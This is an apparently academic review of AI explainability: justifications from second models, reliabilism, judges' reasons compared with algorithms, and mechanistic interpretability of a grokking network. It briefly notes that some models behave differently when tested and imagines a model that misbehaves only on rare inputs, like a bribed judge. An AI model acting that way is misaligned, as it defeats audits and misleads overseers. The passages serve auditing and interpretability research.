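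That seems right about conclusive arguments, but doctors will also meet arguments that only look conclusive. Suppose the two systems answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree about 206 times, with A right in 198 cases and B in 8. If the doctor accepts nine out of ten good arguments from B but also three out of ten bad ones, she will side with B about 67 times, and B will be right in about 7 of those cases. To gain anything by listening to B, she would have to reject more than 96 per cent of its bad arguments.

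Defenders of the proposal give three answers to the worry that people will fall for bad arguments:

- Whether an argument justifies a decision is a separate question from whether people can tell that it does.
- Developers can make a system both reliable and able to give arguments, and a more reliable system will have fewer wrong answers to defend.
- However bad people are at finding mistakes in someone else's reasoning, they are worse at producing sound reasoning from nothing. Scientists use peer review for this reason.

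The first answer is true but doesn't help a doctor who has been fooled. The second is good advice, but the wrong answers that remain will still come with arguments. The third compares a doctor who reads an argument with one who has to construct her own. A hospital would also want to compare the doctor who reads the argument with one who sees only the recommendation and the system's error rate, and it would need an experiment to find out which of them makes better decisions.

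If the second model writes an equally good case for whichever treatment the first recommends, palliative care or chemotherapy, then the existence of an argument is no evidence for either. Defenders expect arguments for wrong answers to contain more false statements and faulty steps, and they cite research in which language models made up more facts when prompted to defend falsehoods. A hospital could check this by having the second model argue for both treatments and testing whether doctors can pick out the better case.

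The arguments still have some value despite this objection. The doctor can confirm that her patient cares about food, and his preference counts in favour of palliative care whoever mentioned it. But she can't treat a fluent argument as a sign that the first model got it right.

### Settling for reliability

Alex John London thinks doctors should choose algorithms as they choose treatments, by how well they work. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) quotes his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London also warns that doctors have sometimes harmed patients by relying on a theory of why a treatment ought to work.

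Buijsman replies that explaining how a drug works is different from explaining the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who can't explain how lithium acts on the brain can still explain why she prescribed it, for instance because it helped similar patients in trials. An algorithm that diagnoses patients or ranks them for a transplant takes over part of the doctor's decision, so it is natural to want the same sort of reasons from it. London's warning partly supports this demand, because the harm came from doctors deciding for the wrong reasons.

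*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends a more detailed version of the appeal to reliability, called computational reliabilism. On Durán's view, people are justified in believing an output if and only if it comes from a reliable system. A system is reliable if it tends to give correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record so far is not enough. Durán looks for three kinds of evidence that a system is reliable: how well developers built and tested it, how well it fits established scientific knowledge, and how it has fared under scrutiny from researchers and others.

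Durán tests this on a notorious example. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the network had picked up some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that its output justified them in believing anyone was a criminal. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and developers can obtain high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully.

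His verdict is convincing, and it shows that evidence of reliability has to include more than a test score. But it was easy to reach because the network's only input was a photograph of a face. A system for allocating kidneys might have hundreds of inputs, most of them medically reasonable. Experts would find it much harder to judge whether that system fits established science without knowing which inputs affect its outputs.

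Durán has also argued, with Karin Jongsma, that explanation tools only move the problem. If a tool shows a doctor why a model gave some output, she needs a reason to believe the tool, and then a reason to believe whatever supports the tool. Buijsman answers that this doesn't have to go on forever, because many explanation tools are not themselves opaque, and some, such as counterfactuals, give correct information about part of a model's behaviour.

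### Publishing the design

Another group of philosophers would justify the system as a whole and let individual decisions inherit the justification. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, want developers and users to publish four things:

- the goal of the system and any moral limits on how it may pursue that goal;
- how the developers translated these into quantities that a computer can measure;
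- how well the system performed, and on what data they tested it;
- proof that the organisation applies the same system to everyone.

They illustrate this with a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. Its goals are to prevent an attack, treat people fairly and avoid disrupting the event. To balance security against disruption, the vendor might treat a missed terrorist and a wrongly excluded fan as equally bad, and train the system to maximise the share of people it classifies correctly.

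The public should see that choice because a highly accurate system can still fail to stop a terrorist. If one of the 50,000 spectators at a match is a terrorist, a system that lets everybody in is 99.998 per cent accurate. Without seeing how the network compares faces, security experts could object that missing a terrorist is far worse than excluding a fan, and others could object to the vendor's definition of fairness or to racial bias in the database of suspects.

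Loi and colleagues borrow part of their argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that just institutions produce just results if people apply the institutions consistently. No system can predict perfectly, and some errors come from respecting people's privacy or from the cost of collecting more data. So if a system's goals are acceptable and it meets them well enough, its decisions are justified even when the prediction behind one of them is wrong. Making an arbitrary exception would be unjust. In their example, a hospital allocates a scarce life-saving resource at random, until the person in charge recognises the head physician's son and gives it to him.

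This would mean that Tom's place is justified if the hospital's published policy is acceptable and the hospital treated him like everyone else. Unlike Babic and colleagues' moral reasons, this justification might not refer to him at all. He could challenge the policy, but he would not learn whether the prediction about his transplant was wrong.

If the translation had been published, patients could at least have learned that the care-management score used cost to measure need. The industry already knew this and was not alarmed, so publicity lets critics object but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Loi and colleagues don't claim that it does. They expect justifications to be imperfect, and want the public to be able to revise them.

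Proof of consistency also has limits. According to Loi and colleagues, an organisation can prove that it used the same rule each time without revealing the rule. But it can consistently apply a discriminatory rule, such as rejecting everyone from certain addresses. Many organisations also retrain their models, so two identical patients could get different results a month apart. Loi and colleagues would require organisations to announce such changes and, in serious cases, to show that the improvement is worth the inconsistency.

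### Knowing that an output is right

Suppose a doctor relies on an opaque system with a good record, and its output happens to be correct. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that she may not *know* it is correct, even though she has evidence that the system is reliable. They assume that knowledge requires *safety*, meaning roughly that the person could not easily have been wrong. If the system had malfunctioned on this patient, the doctor might have seen the same confident number and believed it just as firmly.

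A reliabilist like Durán could reply that a malfunction is not an easy possibility if the system is good enough. How good it must be is open to dispute. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in a hundred, and that possibility of error would seem remote for a decision about parking but much less so for one about surgery.

Access to the system's reasons would help the doctor only if those reasons would have looked different had the output been wrong. If a model gave the same plausible list of symptoms for its correct and incorrect diagnoses, the list would not help her tell which were wrong. The same condition applies to arguments from a second model.

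Baum and colleagues suggest training a second model to identify what influenced the first model's decision and present it as reasons a person might have had, so that users can compare them with good reasons for the decision. Defenders of justification object that even very reliable systems usually rely on proxies. A user who learned that a model used ethnicity or past spending would still have to work out whether the proxy had led to the right answer.

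This is true, but the use of a poor proxy is still a reason to suspect mistakes in other cases. The bank refused the loan applicant because of her postcode, although her debts justified the refusal. Someone who knew only about her debts would have expected the bank to treat her debt-free neighbour correctly.

Similarly, Buijsman argues that software can flag a patient who is unlike the people in the training data, but can't show the doctor whether the model handled that patient sensibly or made a gross mistake. Seeing how the model reached its output might show this. Reasons also help when a doctor and a model disagree, because she can ask whether her judgment or the model's output properly accounts for the facts. He admits that whether people who understand an output are better at spotting mistakes is partly an empirical question.

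Doctors might also learn something from a model's reasons. *Critical Engagement* describes doctors treating a model somewhat like a human colleague, assessing its reasons and revising their own judgements in response. They could do the same with an argument that a second model wrote independently, but they would not learn from it what the first model had found in the data.

### Looking for faults

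Most of this dispute concerns what to tell patients and applicants, but developers want explanations too. Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Position* that explanations for ordinary users should be simple and help them decide whether to trust a prediction. Explanations for the people who build and test models can be complicated, as long as they are faithful and help developers find errors. Biecek and Samek think researchers have concentrated too much on explanations for users, and they want more methods for *questioning* models.

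They don't expect any single method to be perfect. They compare the tools to magnifying lenses, each revealing different aspects of a model. They would also use these tools on supposedly transparent models, since even a model with ten parameters can be difficult to analyse.

A justification does little to help a developer find a fault. Suppose a hospital had paired its pneumonia model with a second model that defended each recommendation. For a young asthma patient with a normal temperature, the second model could have used her age and temperature to write a sensible case for treating her at home. The developers would have learned nothing about the asthma term. To find it, they had to look at what the pneumonia model had learned, or at least test how its predictions changed when they added asthma to a patient's record.

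Babic and colleagues could accept this, because they favour readable models where developers can build them. Their claim is about what Tom needs to hear. But premise seven and its conclusion also require the model to be reliable, and a developer may have to look for the model's motivating reasons to make it reliable.

### Treating like cases alike

One reason to demand transparency is to make sure that a system treats similar people alike. Suppose a bank's model rejects a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, and the second model's justification is that his score is below 720. The bank rejects otherwise similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable by itself, so an employee who considers one application at a time might approve of every decision.

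Defenders of justification agree that this is unfair. They propose collecting the arguments and auditing them regularly for consistency. They add that audits would still be needed if the model were opened, because nobody can tell whether a model is fair just by inspecting it. A lender might include race in a calculation to make its errors more equal between groups, and a model that leaves race out can still be biased, as the care-management score was.

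That is a good case for audits, but their next claim is more doubtful. They hold that only the human's procedure has to be fair, not the model's. Suppose an employee requires a score of 700 from everyone, and the arguments she reads always mention that figure, but the model's hidden cutoff for Indian applicants is 710. By chance, no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. On their view, her decisions have been fair, and if an Indian applicant with 705 applied, she would notice that the model's rejection did not fit the stated rule and would lend him the money.

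She might notice, but doctors who reviewed patients for the care-management programme corrected only a little of its bias. The bank could instead run the model on invented applicants with scores of 705, changing only their ethnicity. The bank would then find the hidden threshold before it harmed anyone, without opening the model or relying on an alert employee.

### Contesting a decision and planning for the next one

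Defenders of justification similarly argue that a successful challenge shows that a decision fails to meet a proper standard, and that how the model arrived at its output has no bearing on this. The argument works well for some of Tom's complaints. If the hospital tells him that younger patients come first because they stand to gain more years of life, he needs no information about the model to argue that age should not count.

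A justification works less well if something has gone wrong in Tom's case. Suppose a clerk has entered another patient's heart attack in his record. If the justification mentions the heart attack, Tom can object at once, and this may help him more than a technical explanation would. If it mentions only his age, the mistake may still affect the model's calculation, and Tom could lose his place because of it while arguing about something else. He would need to see his record and know what his place would have been without the heart attack.

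People also want to know what will improve their chances in future. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a system called GOV-1 that uses a questionnaire to select candidates for all government jobs. GOV-1 is the most reliable system available, but Vaassen argues that if applicants do not know what influences its decisions, they can't prepare for them and lose some of their ability to shape their own lives. Making a system more reliable or less biased would not remove this problem.

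He considers a system transparent to someone to the extent that she can understand what causes its outputs and how they would change if the causes did, so he doesn't ask for the weights. A person can know that turning a switch makes the radio louder without knowing anything about the circuit. The people who run GOV-1 could therefore give applicants much of what he wants by trying different answers to the questionnaire and publishing the effects.

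Defenders of justification reply that applicants are better off trying to meet reasonable standards than catering to a model's quirks. A model might penalise a borrower for his race, which he can't change, whereas a banker who demands good arguments will accept him if his income and credit record are adequate. But this works only if the banker overrules the model. GOV-1 makes the selection itself, so an applicant who meets every reasonable standard may still fail without learning why. Even where standards govern the decision, an applicant can't tell from a standard like "relevant experience" whether to spend the next year in a different job or getting better references.

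### Whom to trust

Defenders of justification make a stronger case when they argue that people mainly need to trust whoever uses a system. They point out that people would reasonably trust a mechanic who refunds customers for failed repairs more than an equally reliable one who doesn't. Likewise, a doctor who has considered the arguments for a recommendation is better able to take responsibility for it than one who has seen only a number or a list of the inputs behind that number.

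This would be valuable to Tom if a doctor had weighed the reasons for his place and could change it. If she routinely approved whatever the system produced, her signature would add little, and he would depend on the evidence that the system is reliable. People trust paracetamol on the same basis, but that evidence stays valid for longer because every packet contains the compound that researchers tested. A hospital may retrain its model after the tests. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested.

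## Judges' written reasons: the comparison with human decisions

A judge writes down the reasons for her ruling, and if the losing side appeals, a higher court considers whether those reasons are good enough, without scanning her brain. Babic and colleagues use this practice as an analogy for justifying the output of an opaque model. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue more broadly in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people who demand to see inside an algorithm may be holding it to a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

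### What an appeal court checks

In American federal courts, an appeal court usually accepts the trial judge's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. Suppose a judge who used to be a prosecutor believes a police officer's account of a search and rejects the defendant's. The defendant may suspect that the judge's old job has made her too ready to believe the police. According to Babic and colleagues, the appeal judges will ask whether the reasons in her written judgment are sound. They will not investigate the defendant's suspicion or substitute their own opinion of whether the officer was telling the truth.

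This saves the courts from holding every trial twice. It also reflects the fact that several good legal arguments can support the same result, so a judgment can stand even if another judge would have argued it differently.

In a footnote, Babic and colleagues allow an exception. Evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant. They call this an extreme case, but it is a problem for the analogy. A bribed judge can write an excellent judgment, especially if the side that paid her also had the better case. If only the quality of the stated reasons mattered, the appeal court would have no grounds to object. So a judge's actual motives matter, and courts presume they are acceptable until someone produces evidence otherwise.

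Much of the review depends on this presumption. The appeal judges accept the trial judge's finding that the officer told the truth because they assume she was trying to work out whether he was lying. If they learn that somebody paid her to believe him, they can't rely on that finding, however well she defended it.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli imagines a parole officer who secretly stands to gain from a prisoner's release. The officer's decisions will remain obscure until his true motives come out. Zerilli adds that machine-learning systems don't have ulterior motives. He is writing about systems trained to predict a known outcome, such as reoffending, and he is probably right about those. But the people who choose the data and the target can have ulterior motives. A company that earns money for each prisoner it houses could sell a parole score that errs towards keeping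 people in prison.

Investigators discover a bribe from a bank transfer or a witness, without examining the judge's brain. The exception therefore shows that motives matter, but not that finding them requires looking inside the decision-maker. Whether inspection is also unnecessary for a model depends on how much outside evidence can reveal about what drives it.

### How well people know their own reasons

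An honest judge could be wrong about why she decided as she did. The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, much as an observer would. Such explanations are correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

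Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this more directly in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. The figure rose to about 26 per cent when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The others generally explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

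The experiment shows that people can give sincere, fluent reasons that can't have produced their choice, but not how often this happens when nobody has switched the photographs. Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that participants never gave reasons for their original choices, so the researchers could not test whether those reasons would have been accurate.

Unlike someone glancing at two faces, a judge also has a written record, time to think and a duty to consider particular factors. But training doesn't remove the problem. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review of research on prejudicial publicity, which found that such publicity affected judges and jurors in similar ways, although the great majority of both did their best to be impartial.

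### Parole decisions and meal breaks

A famous study of Israeli parole hearings seems to show that factors unrelated to a case can affect the ruling. For *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) recorded when judges stopped to eat. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced judges on 50 days over ten months, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Danziger and colleagues found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero during each session, and returned to about 65 per cent after the break.

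If hunger or tiredness caused this, the judges' stated reasons left out something that made an enormous difference to the prisoners. But there are several grounds for doubting that it did:

- The sessions varied in length, so the figures for late cases rest on fewer hearings. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that on most days the rate didn't quite drop to zero.
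- The order of cases was not random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard reported in 2011 that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break, and that such prisoners were less likely to get parole at any time. Danziger's team replied that the effect remained when they took legal representation into account.
- Favourable rulings took longer. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that this could produce part of the decline even if the judges were never hungry or tired.

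Made-up numbers can illustrate Glöckner's point. Suppose a typical refusal of parole takes 5 minutes, a typical grant takes 20, and a judge can roughly tell from the file which kind of case is next. With 10 minutes left before lunch, she will start a case that looks like a refusal but leave one that looks like a grant until afterwards. The last rulings before lunch will then nearly all be refusals, and the first ones after it will include many grants, even though the time of day has not changed the result of any case.

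The study is therefore poor evidence that judges refuse parole because they are hungry, and the true effect of breaks is probably much smaller than it appears in the raw figures. It is still a useful example of checking reasons from the outside. An appeal court reading one refusal could not have noticed the pattern, even if every written reason had been false. The researchers found it by comparing many decisions, and their critics challenged the explanation by examining how the cases were scheduled.

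### The case for a single standard

People tolerate opacity in humans more than in machines. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. If they are right, the demand for transparency partly reflects that mistake and not a special fault in algorithms.

Zerilli and colleagues build on this to argue that human and AI decisions should be explained in the same way. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The *physical stance* explains a thing by its matter and the laws of physics, and the *design stance* explains it by how its parts work together. The *intentional stance* treats it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a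 house, we understand her decision without knowing what her brain cells did.

Officials explain their decisions by citing their beliefs and aims. A judge might say that she gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to help him reform. Since algorithms now make or support such decisions, Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of their outputs should give the equivalent of beliefs, aims and the weight of different factors, and needn't describe how the algorithms work internally.

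Zerilli and colleagues give the example of car insurance. An insurer could tell a driver that her night-time trips counted against her, and that she would have got the cheapest price if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. They contrast this with a House of Lords committee's view in 2018 that it was unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. They worry that such rules would keep accurate systems out of the fields that could benefit most.

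They want regular independent reviews and certification for both humans and machines when the stakes are high, so their proposal does not justify secrecy.

### Short explanations that predict

In his later paper, Zerilli argues that such an explanation is good enough if it is short enough for the person affected to understand and lets people predict what the system would do with other inputs much better than chance. Suppose a parole network tends to rate offenders as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores more than 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Someone who knows this can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scored 7 will get a low rating, even if the network has 80 inputs.

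He also thinks a short explanation can expose a bad reason. Researchers used LIME to examine a network that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that it relied on snow in the background. People don't need to know the network's weights to see that this is a poor way to identify a wolf.

Zerilli's test is open to the objection Rudin raised about COMPAS, that an explanation can predict well and still give the wrong reason. Suppose a model rates 100 prisoners entirely by ethnicity, and for 90 of them age would give the same rating. An explanation that mentions only age will predict 90 ratings correctly and so do very well on Zerilli's test, but it hides the use of ethnicity, which a court would most want to know about. Zerilli accepts that an explanation naming race would be somewhat misleading if the model used age and criminal history, though he thinks it would still be valuable if it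 predicted the scores. The reverse case is more worrying, because a prisoner who hears only about his age has no reason to suspect discrimination.

To show why these explanations matter, Zerilli says that if a tool linked someone's Hispanic heritage with criminality, knowing this would be enough to challenge its decision. An explanation supports such a challenge only if it mentions the heritage, so it must accurately identify which factors drove the output, though it can leave out how the network combined them.

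It is also unclear how accurate an explanation must be. Zerilli argues that it should be at least as accurate as the explanations people give, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithful those are. Peters knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict decisions. Without such a study, the claim that humans and machines are equally opaque is a guess.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

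Even if people and machines were equally opaque, it might be less safe to leave machines unexamined. Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and much the same from person to person, while those in AI systems change quickly and vary with the systems' data and goals. For example, human racism tends to take predictable forms, but a model may discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways.

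This fits how people supervise judges. Courts have rules against judges sitting in cases where money, family ties or personal grudges could distort their judgment. They could write those rules because centuries of experience had shown them what to look for. Nobody had similar experience with driving software when Tesla's system mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, an error that an examiner would hardly think to test for in a learner driver (Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*).

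Hill gives little evidence for how uniform human decision-making is, and if meal breaks did have a large effect on parole, researchers took a long time to notice. But his argument requires only a difference of degree. A new type of model is less familiar than a new judge, and a less familiar decision-maker deserves more scrutiny. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

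### Living up to one's reasons

Peters replies differently to the argument for a single standard. He grants that people sometimes invent reasons after the fact, but thinks that giving a reason also commits them to it. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*, meaning that people shape their later thoughts and actions to fit what they have told others about themselves.

A recruiter might reject an applicant because she dislikes his accent, but say that he lacked experience. If she soon afterwards hires someone with no more experience, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she starts paying attention to experience. The reason she gave then begins to influence her decisions, and her colleagues can use it to predict them.

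When LIME explains a neural network, the explanation has no effect on the network's later decisions. If it attributes a risk score to age when the score actually depends on ethnicity, the network will continue to use ethnicity until a programmer finds the mistake. Peters thinks this makes human-sounding explanations from machines risky. People have learned to trust those who give reasons, partly because they expect them to act consistently with those reasons, and they may extend this trust to a system that can't.

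Follow-up experiments on choice blindness give him some support. When participants chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In another study, researchers falsely told people that they had disagreed with a political statement they had actually agreed with. Many didn't notice and defended the new position. The change in their attitudes often lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the new position.

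These experiments show that people stick to *choices* they have defended. Peters's evidence that they also stick to their stated *reasons* is mainly that people criticise inconsistency, and that such criticism is fairly rare. This is weak evidence because people need to see many cases to notice an inconsistency, and a rejected applicant, for example, doesn't see whom the recruiter hires next. Peters expects the effect to be strongest where other people check decisions, as in medicine and the courts, and he claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines.

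Mindshaping also doesn't help the first person who is given a false explanation. The recruiter who was annoyed by an applicant's accent still misinformed him about why she decided as she did, even if she treats every later applicant as she promised. The political experiment suggests another problem, since people became more consistent by giving up a view they had actually held.

### What a machine could copy

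Consistency is the easiest part of human reason-giving to reproduce. Defenders of justification already propose checking a system's collected arguments for consistency. In the example of the 100 prisoners, such an audit would find ten cases in which an explanation based on age conflicts with the rating. Anyone who investigated them would have a good chance of noticing that ethnicity accounted for all ten.

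Peters doubts that an explanation system could regulate an opaque model without making it less accurate. If the explanation controlled every output, the model would be unnecessary. That is a fair objection to letting the explanation overrule the model automatically, but sending cases where the two conflict to a person would leave the model unchanged and take only that person's time. Swartout's XPLAIN went further in the 1980s by explaining the program with the same medical principles used to produce it.

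Cross-examination may even work better on a machine. A lawyer can ask a judge whether she would have ruled differently if the defendant had been white, but the judge may not know, and nobody can repeat the hearing with only that fact changed. An auditor can rerun a parole model with one fact changed, as the bank could with its invented applicants. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a higher standard would probably be justified if machines could be much more accurate and fair than people, but say they know of nobody who claims that machines could be much more transparent. The ability to rerun a decision is a good reason to claim this, at least for questions about whether a given fact changed the outcome. That reason doesn't extend to a language model's description of its own reasoning, which is another output that needs checking.

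People have to be accountable for a model's decisions, because a model can't lose its job or its reputation. Zerilli and colleagues reply that such threats are unnecessary for a model, because sanctions exist to correct bad human motives. But sanctions also give someone an incentive to find and correct mistakes, so they need to apply to the organisation that uses the model.

Buijsman would put a person in charge of the decision. He thinks opaque systems can support high-stakes decisions as long as a human can explain the result without referring to the system's hidden workings, and he opposes having people merely check its outputs. His approach would restore the commitment that Peters describes, because the person giving the reasons would also make the decision.

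This would work only if the recruiter's reasons determined the result. Buijsman reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with help from an AI system. Those with a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, and they spent less time on the task. A recruiter who has stopped paying attention can still write a sensible reason for rejecting someone, but that reason may have had no influence on the decision. Zerilli and colleagues mention an older experiment that suggests her co-workers might not notice. People in a queue for a photocopier were more willing to let someone in if she said "because I have to make copies", although this gave them no reason to let her in.

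Reruns and records of past decisions can therefore replace much of what reason-giving does for people, but neither can cover every case. Even if each of the parole network's 80 inputs had only two possible values, there would be about 10²⁴ possible prisoner profiles to test. An auditor who has tested a million of them can say how the network treated those and estimate how it will treat similar ones. To claim more, she would need to understand something of how the network computes its ratings, so that she could tell which untested profiles it handles in the same way.

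The most difficult case resembles a bribe. A judge who sells one verdict in her career may be consistent in all the others, and a model could similarly behave well except when a rare combination of inputs appears. The judge's payment may leave a trace in a bank account, but the only traces of the model's exception may be in its training data or weights. An auditor who finds nothing in the data will have to study the network's computations.

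## A small network taken apart completely: modular addition

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a network's computations by studying one that does a very simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They then worked out from its weights and internal activity how it reaches the answer. If inspection can establish what drives a network's output, it should do so here, because the network is tiny and anyone can run it on every possible input.

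### Numbers as angles

People add with a remainder when they work out times on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. On a clock with 113 hours, 60 + 60 comes to 7.

The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its output is the answer with the highest score. The network is a transformer, the design behind large language models, but it has only one layer. Four *attention heads* bring together information about the two numbers, and a block of 512 neurons then processes it. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

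Nobody programmed the network to use angles, but training produced a method much like a clock:

1. Turn each number into an angle, so that the numbers are spaced evenly around a circle.
2. Add the two angles.
3. Score each candidate answer by how closely its own angle matches the total.

For inputs a and b, the score of a candidate c is

score of c = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the number we divide by, and k is a whole number called the *frequency*. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, and with k = 2, the angle between them doubles. The cosine is 1 when the angles match and −1 when they differ by half a turn.

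Take a circle of five numbers (p = 5, k = 1), on which each step is 72°. To add 3 and 4, add 216° and 288° to get 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°. The number at 144° is 2, and 2 is indeed the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it can't add the angles directly. Instead it uses a formula from school trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. In the example, the two products are −0.25 and 0.56, and −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°. The network uses a similar formula to get the sine, and a third to compare the total with each candidate.

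With 113 numbers on the circle, one frequency would not separate the candidates well. If k were 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network instead adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2, because the five waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

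### Removing parts of the network

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as they changed the inputs. Five cosine terms of the kind above accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula at a single frequency.

However, a pattern can be present in a network without affecting its output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) separates methods that only observe a network from methods that change it to see what happens. Nanda and colleagues used both kinds. They measured each change's effect on the network's *loss*, a penalty that is close to zero when the network gives nearly all its probability to the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly over 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

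| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only ten combinations of neuron activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten combinations, the network does worse than guessing. The researchers also removed frequencies from the scores one at a time. Removing any of the five raised the loss substantially, while removing any other did no harm.

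These results are much better evidence of faithfulness than a fitted formula like LIME's, because the researchers changed the network itself and it behaved as their account predicted. But two of the changes improved its scores, apparently because the network contains some clutter that slightly worsens them and that the account leaves out. This omission hardly matters for explaining the right answers. If the network had made many mistakes, though, the clutter might have caused them, and the account would have missed what an investigator most wanted to know.

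### Right answers from memory

The network did not use this method from the start. For roughly the first 1,400 rounds of training, it memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. It got the others right only after about 10,000 rounds. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

To find out what was happening in between, Nanda and colleagues repeated their removal tests on versions of the network saved during training. At the end of the memorising period, removing the five frequencies did little damage to the network's performance on the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 rounds the damage grew steadily, although the network's results on both sets of pairs barely changed. The new method was therefore forming before it was visible in the network's answers. The memorised material then faded, because the training procedure penalises large weights and the new method could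 work with smaller ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism as it develops.

The memorising network and the finished one would have scored the same on the training pairs. Testing on new pairs would have revealed the difference, but thousands of training rounds later than the removal tests did.

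### Causal scrubbing

A removal test can be misleading, because setting part of a network's activity to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. In 2022 Lawrence Chan, who also worked on the addition study, and his colleagues proposed *causal scrubbing*, which swaps activity between inputs instead. The tester uses the explanation to list which parts of the network matter and which inputs those parts treat alike. She then makes every swap that should be harmless if the explanation is correct and checks whether the network still performs as well.

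According to the explanation of the addition network, the ten combinations of neuron activity depend only on the remainder of a + b. To apply the test, a researcher could run the network on 3 and 4 but replace the values of these combinations with ones recorded when it was adding 50 and 70, which also leaves remainder 7. She would replace the rest of the neurons' activity with values from a randomly chosen pair. The network should still answer 7. If accuracy falls when she repeats this for many pairs, the explanation must either group together inputs that the network treats differently or leave out a part that matters.

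An explanation under which every neuron matters and no two inputs are alike permits no swaps, so the network's performance can't fall and the explanation passes automatically. A good result is therefore stronger evidence when the explanation permits many swaps. Random swaps also test typical cases, so they could miss a rare combination of inputs for which the explanation is wrong.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

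*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) deals with both problems by using an explanation of a network to prove a *lower bound* on its accuracy, a level that the accuracy can't be below. The proof has to assume the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. An explanation that leaves out too much therefore gives a low bound, and one that includes everything gives a very long proof.

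The researchers tried this on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. These networks have one attention head and no block of neurons. The researchers studied the weights and found that the head attends far more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share of attention by about 3.4, and the network then copies what it attends to.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, without using any of this. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is why the researchers stopped at four numbers.

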